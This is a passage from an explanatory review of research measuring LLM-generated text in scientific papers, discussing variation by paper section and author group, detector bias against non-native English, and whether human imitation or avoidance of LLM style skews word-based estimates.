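The sources agree more on where LLM text appears than on how much there is. Liang and colleagues found higher shares of LLM text in the abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions of computer science papers than in the methods and experiments. DeHaan and colleagues concluded that authors use LLMs evenly across sections, which is compatible because the three sections they compared are all among those where Liang and colleagues found higher shares.

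In computer science abstracts, Liang and colleagues also estimated higher shares of LLM-modified sentences for first authors who post more preprints (22.9% against 20.0%), for papers that closely resemble another paper (23.0% against 18.7%) and for papers under 5,000 words (22.0% against 19.3%). These gaps are small, and field or topic could explain some of them.

Cong and Zhu found larger differences between authors. By the end of 2023, the flagged share was nearly three times as high for junior researchers as for senior ones. It was also higher for non-native English speakers than for native speakers, and reached nearly 25% for researchers from East Asia. On bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, Liang and colleagues found somewhat higher shares for China and continental Europe than for North America and the United Kingdom.

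This pattern could come from people using LLMs for help with English, but a detector that mistakes non-native English for machine text would produce it too. Liang's dissertation reports that seven widely used detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers.

The check on old papers is especially useful here because researchers can run it separately for each group. In Cong and Zhu's corrected figures, the shares for native and non-native speakers were stable and near zero before ChatGPT and separated only afterwards. Liang and colleagues note that their estimates for 2022 were low even though many of that year's authors were multilingual. A constant bias would have appeared in the older papers, so the gaps probably reflect real differences in use. Their size is less certain, since non-native speakers may use LLMs in ways that are easier to detect, such as translation.

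### People who write like the models

Every estimate that uses papers from before 2023 as a baseline assumes that people who write without an LLM still write as they did then. That may no longer be true. Miletić and Falk suggest that researchers who often read LLM text may unconsciously adopt its style, and Geng and colleagues raise the same possibility. None of these studies measures this effect.

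A modest shift in human word use would matter for the estimates based on single words. Suppose authors working unaided now use "utilize" 50% more often than before because they keep seeing it in other people's papers. The human rate would rise from 222 to 333 per million, and the estimated share of rewritten text would fall from 16% to 9%. If they used it twice as often as before, the estimated share would fall almost to zero.

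Geng and colleagues write that some researchers may instead have begun to avoid "delve" and similar expressions in late 2023 and early 2024. One reason, according to Liang and colleagues, who cite Lepp and Smith, is that peer reviewers now take words like "delve" as a sign that an author may not be a native speaker, so writers try to remove them before submitting. This makes word-based estimates of LLM use too low, especially for the authors who most fear that association, because they take the most trouble to remove the words.

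Imitation of ChatGPT's style is a less convincing explanation for what Huang and colleagues found. A few fashionable words are far from enough to trigger their detector, and the share of computer science prose it flagged rose from 9.5% to 35.0% in one year. People would have had to change their writing thoroughly and fast. Still, the check on old papers can't rule out imitation, because their writers had never read ChatGPT's prose. Ruling it out would require testing the detector on recent passages that researchers verifiably wrote without an LLM, for example under supervision, and finding that it doesn't flag them.
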